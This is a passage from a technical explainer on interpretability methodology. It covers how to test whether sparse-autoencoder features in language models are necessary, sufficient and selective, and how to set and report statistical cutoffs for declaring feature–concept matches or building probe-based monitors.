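Suppose a feature has direction *d* and activity *f* on some input, and the layer's activations are *h*. Ablation replaces *h* with *h* − *fd*, which removes the feature's contribution. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *sd*, where the researcher chooses the strength *s*. The rest of the model then runs on the changed activations.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a particular context. Harding's use criterion also requires selectivity, meaning that the edit changes only what depends on the concept.

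| Property | Test | Effect of redundancy | Effect of an oversized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the feature and see whether the behaviour disappears | A duplicate takes over, so a feature the model uses looks unnecessary | General damage looks like the loss of one function |
| Sufficiency | Steer and see whether the behaviour appears | Usually little, since pushing one copy can be enough | The behaviour appears at activity levels that never occur naturally |
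| Selectivity | Measure unrelated outputs as well | The intended effect may be too small to compare with side effects | Side effects swamp the intended effect |

Ablating features in groups reduces the problem of redundancy. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 most important features of a standard SAE lowered accuracy at recognising actions from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones made almost no difference. In an SAE trained to keep its features steady across video frames, removing ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. How necessary a feature looks therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up the information. These tests measured the accuracy of a probe trained on the features, so they show which features the probe relied on, not whether the video model uses them.

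Two SAEs trained on the same layer can also split its activations into different features. One SAE's feature may correspond to several in another, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares each ablation with replacements built from several features as well as with the single best match. It uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune.

### Choosing the output, the edit and the controls

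In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a probe trained to predict whether a statement is true from one layer of the model. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

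They then ablated three sets of features. Ablating those near the top of both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and ablating the shared features removed only 5.7% of the size of the activations on average, so general damage doesn't explain the flips.

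The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with flip rates of 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The random features were also a weak control. They were matched in number, but most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so ablating random ones removes very little. A stricter control would use features that are active on the same prompts and make edits of about the same size.

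The experiment also doesn't establish that the model was using information about truth. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of causal control, and it is good evidence that the features affect the answer. But a feature that simply promotes the word "True" would have the same effect. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could ask the same questions in a format where the correct answer is sometimes another word.

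The researcher also has to choose how strongly to steer. A natural unit is the feature's highest recorded activity. When Guo and colleagues added that amount, the effect on the answer differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for 4 to 24% of features, depending on the model. At five times that amount, the effect differed by more than half for 65 to 74% of features. Many studies steer beyond the feature's natural range. *Many Are My Names* uses twice the feature's peak activity so that the effects are easy for a judge to read. *SAEExplainer* sets the strength by how much steering changes the model's output distribution, which makes it easier to compare features whose activities are on different scales.

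Steering experiments also need controls, since SAEs with partly random directions did about as well as trained ones at causal editing. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that search for features, measures how much more text about the target concept steering produces than the stronger control condition does.

Finally, before running the test, the researcher should set the smallest effect that will count. For a feature labelled "plural subject", the rule might be that ablation must lower the log-odds of "are" over "is" by at least 0.5 on new prompts with plural subjects, enough to turn an even chance of "are" into 38%. The drop must also be larger than the drop from similar-sized edits to each of 20 control features. Exceeding all 20 is enough for one feature chosen in advance, but a search over many features also needs a correction like the one in Khera's ablation test.

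Setting criteria before an experiment makes it easier to see when a prediction fails. Guo and colleagues expected interactions between features to account for most of the error in their predictions when they ablated a whole set of features. They required this to hold in at least three of four models, and reported that it held in only one.

### Scoring what activates a feature and what it changes

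Scores based on predicting a feature's activity are "entirely correlational", as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* acknowledges. Several recent studies therefore add a second score for the feature's effect on the model's output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, start by listing the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output layer. The **input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the **output score**, they steer the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token on the list:

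output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability, after steering minus before

If a token has a probability of at least 1%, at most 99 others can rank above it, so its rank hardly matters in a vocabulary of many thousands. A cutoff of 0.01 therefore means roughly that steering gives one listed token a 1% chance of coming next. This cutoff is easy to meet because the steering strength is ten times the activity of the prompt's most active feature.

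Few of the 6,800 features from two Gemma models had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores typically occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Before any features were removed, a steered text contained an average of between 0.5 and 0.6 listed tokens. Removing features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, raised this average by about 0.4. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4.

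Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the published SAE scores on the steering benchmark AxBench. But the unfiltered features also scored higher in their own run than in the published one. Compared with their own run, filtering with a cutoff of 0.1 raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

A model can use a feature that has a low output score. One feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with this feature made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The model evidently uses the feature, but the output score misses the effect because "school" is apparently not on the list of tokens that the score checks. A cutoff on the output score is sensible for finding features that promote their own tokens, but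 it would wrongly reject many features that the model uses as information about its input.

Other studies set their cutoffs differently:

| Study | What activates the feature | What the feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Input score, with 0.1 as the line between low and high | Output score, with cutoffs from 0.0001 to 0.9 |
| *Look Before You Steer* | Top 300 features by contrast in activity | Output score of at least 0.01 |
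| *Many Are My Names* | Active in at least 40% of samples at turn boundaries, or 60% at pronouns | Same effect in at least 10 of 12 texts, in at least two of six groups |
| *SAEExplainer* | Higher average activity on activating texts than on neutral ones | Comparison with texts steered by random features |
| *SAEScientist-Bench* | Separate scores for activation and selectivity | Gain over the stronger control |

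In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), all 300 features selected from a Llama model passed the 0.01 cutoff. The paper suggests that the larger SAE had more features relevant to refusing requests, which may be right, but a cutoff that removes nothing provides no evidence that some of the features matter more than others. The rule in *Many Are My Names* is much stricter about consistency, but its judge first looks for the most coherent effect. Running random directions through the same procedure would show how often the judge finds an effect by chance.

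*SAEScientist-Bench* averages its scores for activation, selectivity and steering into one. A feature with perfect scores for activation and selectivity and zero for steering would get 67 out of 100, and that single number would not show that the feature failed on steering.

### Why activation data cannot settle the effect

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation for why the two kinds of score diverge. Their paper opens with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked as most strongly associated with the answer raised this to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it is an illustration rather than independent evidence.

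Ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies over the activations they produce, but steering can push the activations in a direction in which they never varied on those prompts. The recorded data can't show how the output will respond to such a push, just as altitude readings along a straight road can't show how the ground beside it slopes. Two models could have the same activations and outputs on every recorded prompt and still respond to the push in opposite ways. No correlation, significance test or probe computed from those recordings can distinguish the two models.

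The proof allows any output function that fits the data, including ones with an arbitrary slope in directions where the recorded activations did not vary. Stronger assumptions about the model could narrow the possibilities. In Guo and colleagues' data, about 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay in such directions. That figure is so high partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and a larger sample would cover more directions.

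A researcher with access to the model can estimate an edit's effect on the output from the gradient, which is the slope of the output in every direction. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient. Multiplying it by the edit and averaging over prompts gives the estimate, which Guo and colleagues call the edit's **attribution**.

They compared this with the prediction of a linear probe, which fits a line to the output and the feature's activity across prompts. The gap between the two has exactly three parts:

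probe's prediction − attribution = slope error + omitted variables − covariance

- **Slope error** (the "Stein residual") arises when the output curves. A line fitted across different prompts can be steeper or flatter than the model's response around each one.
- **Omitted variables** are things that normally change along with the feature but that the edit leaves alone. Suppose two features always have the same activity and the model reads only the second. A probe on the first predicts a full effect, but steering the first does nothing.
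- **Covariance** arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the model responds to it, with a slope of 1, only on that prompt. Multiplying the average activity (1) by the average slope (0.1) gives an effect of 0.1, but the true average is 1. This part is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

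Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on four models, with one SAE each, using tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. They ablated single features and checked whether each method had correctly predicted if the answer's log-probability would rise or fall. Errors are measured in standard deviations of that log-probability within each task.

| Model | SAE features | Right direction: gradient | Right direction: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
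|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe scores worse than a coin flip mainly because of how Guo and colleagues count. Their probe reads only the last token of the prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, and they count that as a wrong direction whenever the ablation has any effect. The probe did better in their steering tests, which edit the last token. When they steered by each feature's highest recorded activity, the probe got the direction right for 65 to 83% of features from the statistical ranking, compared with 95 to 98% for attribution. The steering results are a fairer measure of the gradient's advantage, which is still clear.

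For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient also overstated the effect of a small steering step, typically by a factor of 130 to 400.

Features chosen by attribution also had larger effects. Guo and colleagues used attribution to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated them on new prompts. Ablating these sets changed the answer more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. The advantage over the statistical ranking from the Turkey example was less certain, and could be due to which tasks the study happened to include.

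A feature can detect a concept accurately even if it has little effect on the model's answer. For example, a feature could fire on every mention of Turkey and on nothing else, yet barely affect the answer because other features carry the same information. A large attribution also doesn't show which concept a feature represents. The experiments measured only the probability of the correct answer, so a feature with no effect there might still affect the model's tone or its output on a different task.

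### Matching directions with a cosine of 0.9

Some studies match a feature to a concept by direction alone. They count a match when the feature's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the concept's true direction, or with a probe's estimate of it if the true direction is unknown. In a July 2026 forum post, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, mohamed_bal reported that 17 of the 22 features (77%) "recovered" by this criterion in a weak SAE were "causally inert".

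In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used a toy network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features each on the eight-dimensional representations, found the SAE feature closest to each of the 22, and tested that SAE feature by ablation and steering.

The 77% is a share of the best matches for all 22 features, including matches below the 0.9 cutoff. In SAEs with the weak settings, on average only about 11% of matches, or two or three out of 22, reached 0.9, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 inert matches as above it. That 11% is no better than chance, because 128 random directions in eight dimensions would also reach 0.9 for about 11% of features. Random directions would almost never reach 0.9 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, so the same cutoff is much stricter there.

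Bal later retrained both SAEs with tighter control of randomness. In the weak SAE, 18 of the 22 matches passed the cutoff, and three of those 18 were inert. In the well-trained SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert. Two or three matches in the weak SAE had passed before, with supposedly the same settings, which suggests that its rates are unreliable.

The five matches in the rerun were inert because each SAE feature pointed almost exactly opposite to the feature it was supposed to match. An SAE feature can't have negative activity, so these never fired when the true feature was present. Bal had counted them as matches by ignoring the sign of the cosine, and a cutoff that took account of the sign would have rejected all five. They still worked well for steering, since pushing them to negative values produced the true feature in the output with few side effects.

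"Inert" here means that the hit rate was zero. A researcher can check this without any intervention by running the SAE on examples of the concept. Bal recommends this check as a first step, and it is sensible for anyone who relies on cosine similarity.

There is very little evidence from real models. Bal tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Because these estimates were rough, Bal lowered the cutoff for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match above this cutoff, and one of the seven matching features never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the true share of matching features that never fire on their concept could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

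## Fixing the final cutoff and reporting it

After these tests, someone still has to decide whether to declare that the feature matches the concept. The right decision depends on how people will use the result, so the same feature can pass for one purpose and fail for another. The following case, including its numbers, is invented to show how.

### An invented case: "gives medical advice"

A team is considering the label "gives medical advice" for an SAE feature. The team sets the activation threshold on one set of texts, then tests the feature once on 100,000 other texts, drawn at random from those the claim covers.

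| | Gives medical advice | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Feature silent | 370 | 98,730 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 630 / 900 = 0.70 |
| Hit rate | 630 / 1,000 = 0.63 |
| F1 | 1,260 / 1,900 = 0.66 |
| IoU | 630 / 1,270 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.66 |
| d-prime | 3.1 |

Yan and colleagues' formula gives the IoU a margin of about 0.04, so the true value probably lies between 0.46 and 0.53. That holds only if the team ran no other test on the held-out texts. If the team had also used those texts to choose among 1,000 labels, the margin would be 0.06.

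Whether the feature passes depends on which cutoff is borrowed. It easily passes Network Dissection's IoU cutoff of 0.04 and also passes InterPLM's F1 cutoff of 0.5. It would fail an IoU cutoff of 0.5, because its unrounded IoU is 0.496. With four more hits among the same 900 firings, it would have passed.

### The best F1 is not the lowest cost

Suppose the team's threshold has the highest F1 score of any threshold. An engineer who wants to use the feature as a monitor compares that threshold with a higher one and a lower one. The last three columns give the weighted total of the errors, with each false alarm counting as one.

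| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | F1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 450 | 60 | 0.60 | **610** | 2,810 | 11,060 |
| Best F1 | 630 | 270 | 0.66 | 640 | **2,120** | 7,670 |
| Low | 850 | 3,000 | 0.35 | 3,150 | 3,750 | **6,000** |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the low threshold is the best of the three, even though F1 falls by almost half and only 22% of its alarms are correct. It catches 220 more texts than the best-F1 threshold but raises 2,730 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra hit. The engineer therefore doesn't need an exact ratio, because the low threshold beats the best-F1 one whenever a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

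*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses stated weights in this way to set thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On the validation data, the weight is 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests and 5 for the miss rate on attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, how much one false alarm counts relative to one miss depends on prevalence, as it does for Youden's J. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, one miss would count about 100 times as much as one false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight. Anyone who publishes weights should say whether they apply to rates or to counts.

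The Gemini study also tests monitors with two thresholds. The probe's score settles the clear cases, and those between the thresholds go to a language model, which takes more compute. In the invented example, 2,950 texts lie between the low threshold and the best-F1 threshold. If a second check were always right and counted a tenth as much as a false alarm, checking those texts would reduce the total from 6,000 to 3,565. If each check counted as much as a false alarm, the total would rise to 6,220. A second check is therefore useful only if it counts for less than acting on a false alarm.

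The engineer should also compare the feature with other monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the answer that the full input lacks. A feature can still beat a particular classifier that reads the text, or do the same job with less compute, but the engineer has to measure whether it does.

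The paper also calculates how many examples are needed to certify a limit on the false-alarm rate. A limit of 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent inputs without the concept, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. Meeting either limit doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects the concept, so the hit rate has to be tested separately.

### From a score to a declaration

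The engineer weighs the harm from errors on single texts. A researcher listing candidate features, or an auditor writing a finding, has to decide whether the label itself is right, and so weighs the harm of declaring a false match against that of missing a real one.

The cost rule for a single text carries over, with P, the probability that the match is real given the evidence, in place of the probability that the text contains the concept. Declaring is the better choice when

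P > cost of a false discovery / (cost of a false discovery + cost of a missed match)

*Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression* derives an equivalent rule for geneticists, who test thousands of genes at once.

To estimate P, the researcher can use the two-groups model, which *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) describes. The model assumes that some share of the candidates are real and the rest are null, and that each group has its own distribution of scores. Bayes' rule then gives

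odds that the match is real = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio compares real matches with false ones.

The team must first define a "real" match, which in the invented case is a label that people confirmed in a thorough check. The team had already checked 400 labels from the same procedure and confirmed 100 of them, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. An IoU between 0.45 and 0.55 was found for 40 of the 100 confirmed labels and 8 of the 300 others. The likelihood ratio is (40/100) / (8/300) = 15, so the odds become 5 to 1 and P is 83%. Because only 48 labels had scores in that range, P could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%.

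For the researcher, a false candidate wastes an hour of testing, and a missed feature is four times as bad. The cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, and the feature's probability is above that, so it goes on the list. For the auditor, the loss is 20 units for a wrong finding and 5 for a missed one, so the cutoff is 20 / (20 + 5) = 80%. The match has a one-in-six chance of being false, so its probability of being true is about 83%, and the auditor should declare it if the only choices are yes and no.

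### When the verdict should be "undetermined"

The auditor can also postpone the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains Chow's 1970 rule for when to do this. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of *c*, where *c* is less than one half, the rule is to accept when the probability is above 1 − *c*, reject when it is below *c*, and abstain in between.

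With unequal costs, the two limits become

- **declare** if P > 1 − (cost of postponing / cost of a false discovery);
- **reject** if P < cost of postponing / cost of a missed match.

If postponing gives the auditor a loss of one unit, from further testing, the limits are 95% for declaring and 20% for rejecting. At 83%, the expected loss is 3.3 units for declaring, 4.2 for rejecting and 1 for postponing, so the verdict is "undetermined". When the loss from postponing is too large, the declaration limit falls below the rejection limit and "undetermined" is no longer a possible verdict.

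The auditor might next test the label on near misses, such as news about medical research and fiction set in hospitals. Suppose that 80% of confirmed labels pass such a test and only 10% of false ones do. A pass would multiply the odds by 8 and raise P to 98%, enough to declare the match. A failure would lower P to 53%, which leaves the verdict undetermined. These figures assume that the near-miss result is independent of the IoU once we know whether the label is right. To claim that the model also *uses* the feature, the auditor needs a causal test too.

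Golbari and colleagues include a similar verdict in their search for visual concepts in the brain. Their system declares or rejects a region only when the recorded brain scans cover enough images of the concept and its near misses. Otherwise it labels the result "insufficiently validated" or "inconclusive" and proposes images for the next experiment. Separating these results from rejections is useful because a lack of suitable images, unlike a failed test, is not evidence against a label.

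The three users of the invented feature therefore reach different verdicts:

| User | Costs | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher listing candidates | False candidate 1, missed feature 4 | List if P is above 20% | List it |
| Auditor writing a finding | False finding 20, missed finding 5, postponing 1 | Declare above 95%, reject below 20% | Undetermined |
| Engineer building a monitor | Miss 20, false alarm 1 | Lowest total cost on the texts to be monitored | Use the low threshold, unless another monitor does better |

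The researcher doesn't need a separate "undetermined" verdict, because listing a feature already means that it needs more tests. The engineer doesn't need P, because the monitor's measured error rates will hold as long as the texts stay similar, even if the feature really responds to the names of drugs and the label is wrong. But the auditor's readers would apply the label to new kinds of text, where a wrong label matters.

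### If the costs and priors are guesses

Nobody knows exactly how bad a false finding is, or what share of proposed labels are right, but anyone who sets a cutoff is still guessing. *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing* shows that any probability cutoff implies a ratio between the harm of a false discovery and the harm of a missed match. Someone who declares a match whenever it has at most a 5% chance of being false is treating one false discovery as 19 times as bad as one missed match.

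*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) makes the same argument about the usual significance level of 0.05. It recommends treating the costs or priors as equal when they are unknown. Equal priors are a poor default for a search through SAE features, because nearly all feature-concept pairs are unrelated.

Published studies can provide a rough starting point. Dalal and colleagues confirmed 27% of the pairs they tested in networks trained on images of plants, with an average of 40% at middle layers and 12% at deep ones. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, about one feature in eight passed. Each figure is the share that passed a particular test, and some of those matches may be false.

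The team can then check whether the verdict changes over a plausible range. Keeping the likelihood ratio at 15 gives:

| Prior share of real matches | P | Researcher | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | List | Undetermined |
| 25% | 83% | List | Undetermined |
| 12% | 67% | List | Undetermined |
| 1% | 13% | Do not list | Reject |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | Do not list | Reject |

Both verdicts stay the same for any prior between 1.6% and 56%, so the team can defend them without knowing whether the true share is 12% or 40%. This defense does not apply if the label came from an unfiltered search through thousands of features.

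The Boltz-1 study ran a similar check on a real cutoff. It used a stability score to choose which SAE features to evaluate fully. The cutoff was 0.5, a round number fixed in advance. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.70 increased the share of evaluated features that were interpretable from 35% to 64%, but reduced the share of interpretable features found from 71% to 29%. Across that range, finding each interpretable feature took 1.6 to 2.8 evaluations, compared with 8.3 without the filter. The case for filtering therefore doesn't depend on 0.5 being the best cutoff, and according to the paper it isn't. The percentages are rough because only 17 features were interpretable in total.

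If people can't agree at all on how bad each error or delay would be, they can cap the number of cases left undecided. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) develops such a method. An audit team with time to retest 20 features could set its two limits so that about 20 fall between them. This choice still implies a judgment about how bad postponing is, but a team may find it easier to agree on a number of features.

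### Whether the field should share one cutoff

Studies are harder to compare when each uses its own cutoff. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that methods use incompatible metrics and calls for standard protocols and reporting. A shared cutoff would also prevent researchers from adjusting how much each type of error counts to get a cutoff that their feature passes.

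The Gemini study shows how much such an adjustment can change the results. The researchers raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests, ranks first with the new weights and eighth with the old ones, although its own errors are the same in both. The researchers disclosed the change and published both sets of results, so readers can see which conclusions depend on it.

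But a shared cutoff can be easier to pass in some studies than in others. Mudge and colleagues point out that a fixed significance level gets easier to pass as the sample grows. A fixed F1 cutoff also gets harder to pass as the concept gets rarer. The statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote in 1957 that the significance level should vary with the problem (cited in Lakens, 2019), but social scientists settled on 0.05.

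If every study published its counts at a range of thresholds, readers could compare studies at any common cutoff, even if the field never agreed on a standard one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) discusses decision curves, which plot a classifier's net benefit over the range of thresholds relevant to a decision. A monitor's net benefit is its number of hits minus a penalty for false alarms, which is their number divided by the cost ratio. At a ratio of 20, the invented feature's net benefit is 700 at the low threshold and 616.5 at the best-F1 threshold. A reader with a different ratio could use the full curve to choose a different threshold.

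### What a report must state

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every such study should report, including the test's intended use, the reason for each cutoff, whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the data, and how they handled indeterminate results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI.

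A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in a radiology journal in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% gave the table of test results against true diagnoses or explained what happened to indeterminate results, and only one gave a registration number. For interpretability, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers together develop, and keep revising, guidelines that set minimum requirements. It also warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

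For a claim that a component represents a concept, the minimum is:

- the claim, the inputs it covers and its intended use;
- who or what labelled the inputs, and how well the labels agreed;
- the activation threshold and the declaration cutoff, the reason for each, and whether the researcher fixed them before the test;
- the costs and prior behind the cutoff, and the range over which the verdict stays the same;
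- all four counts at the chosen threshold, and the curve across other thresholds;
- the margin of error, and how many components, concepts and thresholds the search covered;
- the null, and the results of near-miss and causal tests, including failures;
- the verdict (declared, rejected or undetermined) and, if it is undetermined, what evidence would settle it.

### Signs of a cutoff chosen afterwards

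Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, used records from 44,503 people to measure how much researchers overstate a test's accuracy when they use the same data to choose its cutoff and evaluate it. The best cutoff in the full data was 8 points. They drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people each, typically including about ten with depression, and picked the best cutoff in each study. These cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the hit rate looked 6.4 percentage points too high on average. The excess fell to 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 people per study, and there was almost no bias when every study used a cutoff of 8.

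In interpretability, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features says that researchers typically choose activation thresholds after the fact, and that most papers don't state in advance what would refute a label. A registered plan with a date is the best evidence that a cutoff came first. Without one, these signs should make a reader suspicious, though each can have an innocent explanation:

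- The cutoff is an odd number, such as 0.47, just below the score of the paper's main example.
- It changes between models or datasets without a stated reason.
- The paper reports scores only at the best threshold, or uses the same data to choose the threshold and to measure the result.
- The costs first appear alongside the results, or change without the earlier results.
- Every selected feature passes, and the paper presents this as a finding. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids this mistake. The study took the 150 highest-scoring features in each setting, all of which passed its threshold, and explained that this followed from how it had selected them.
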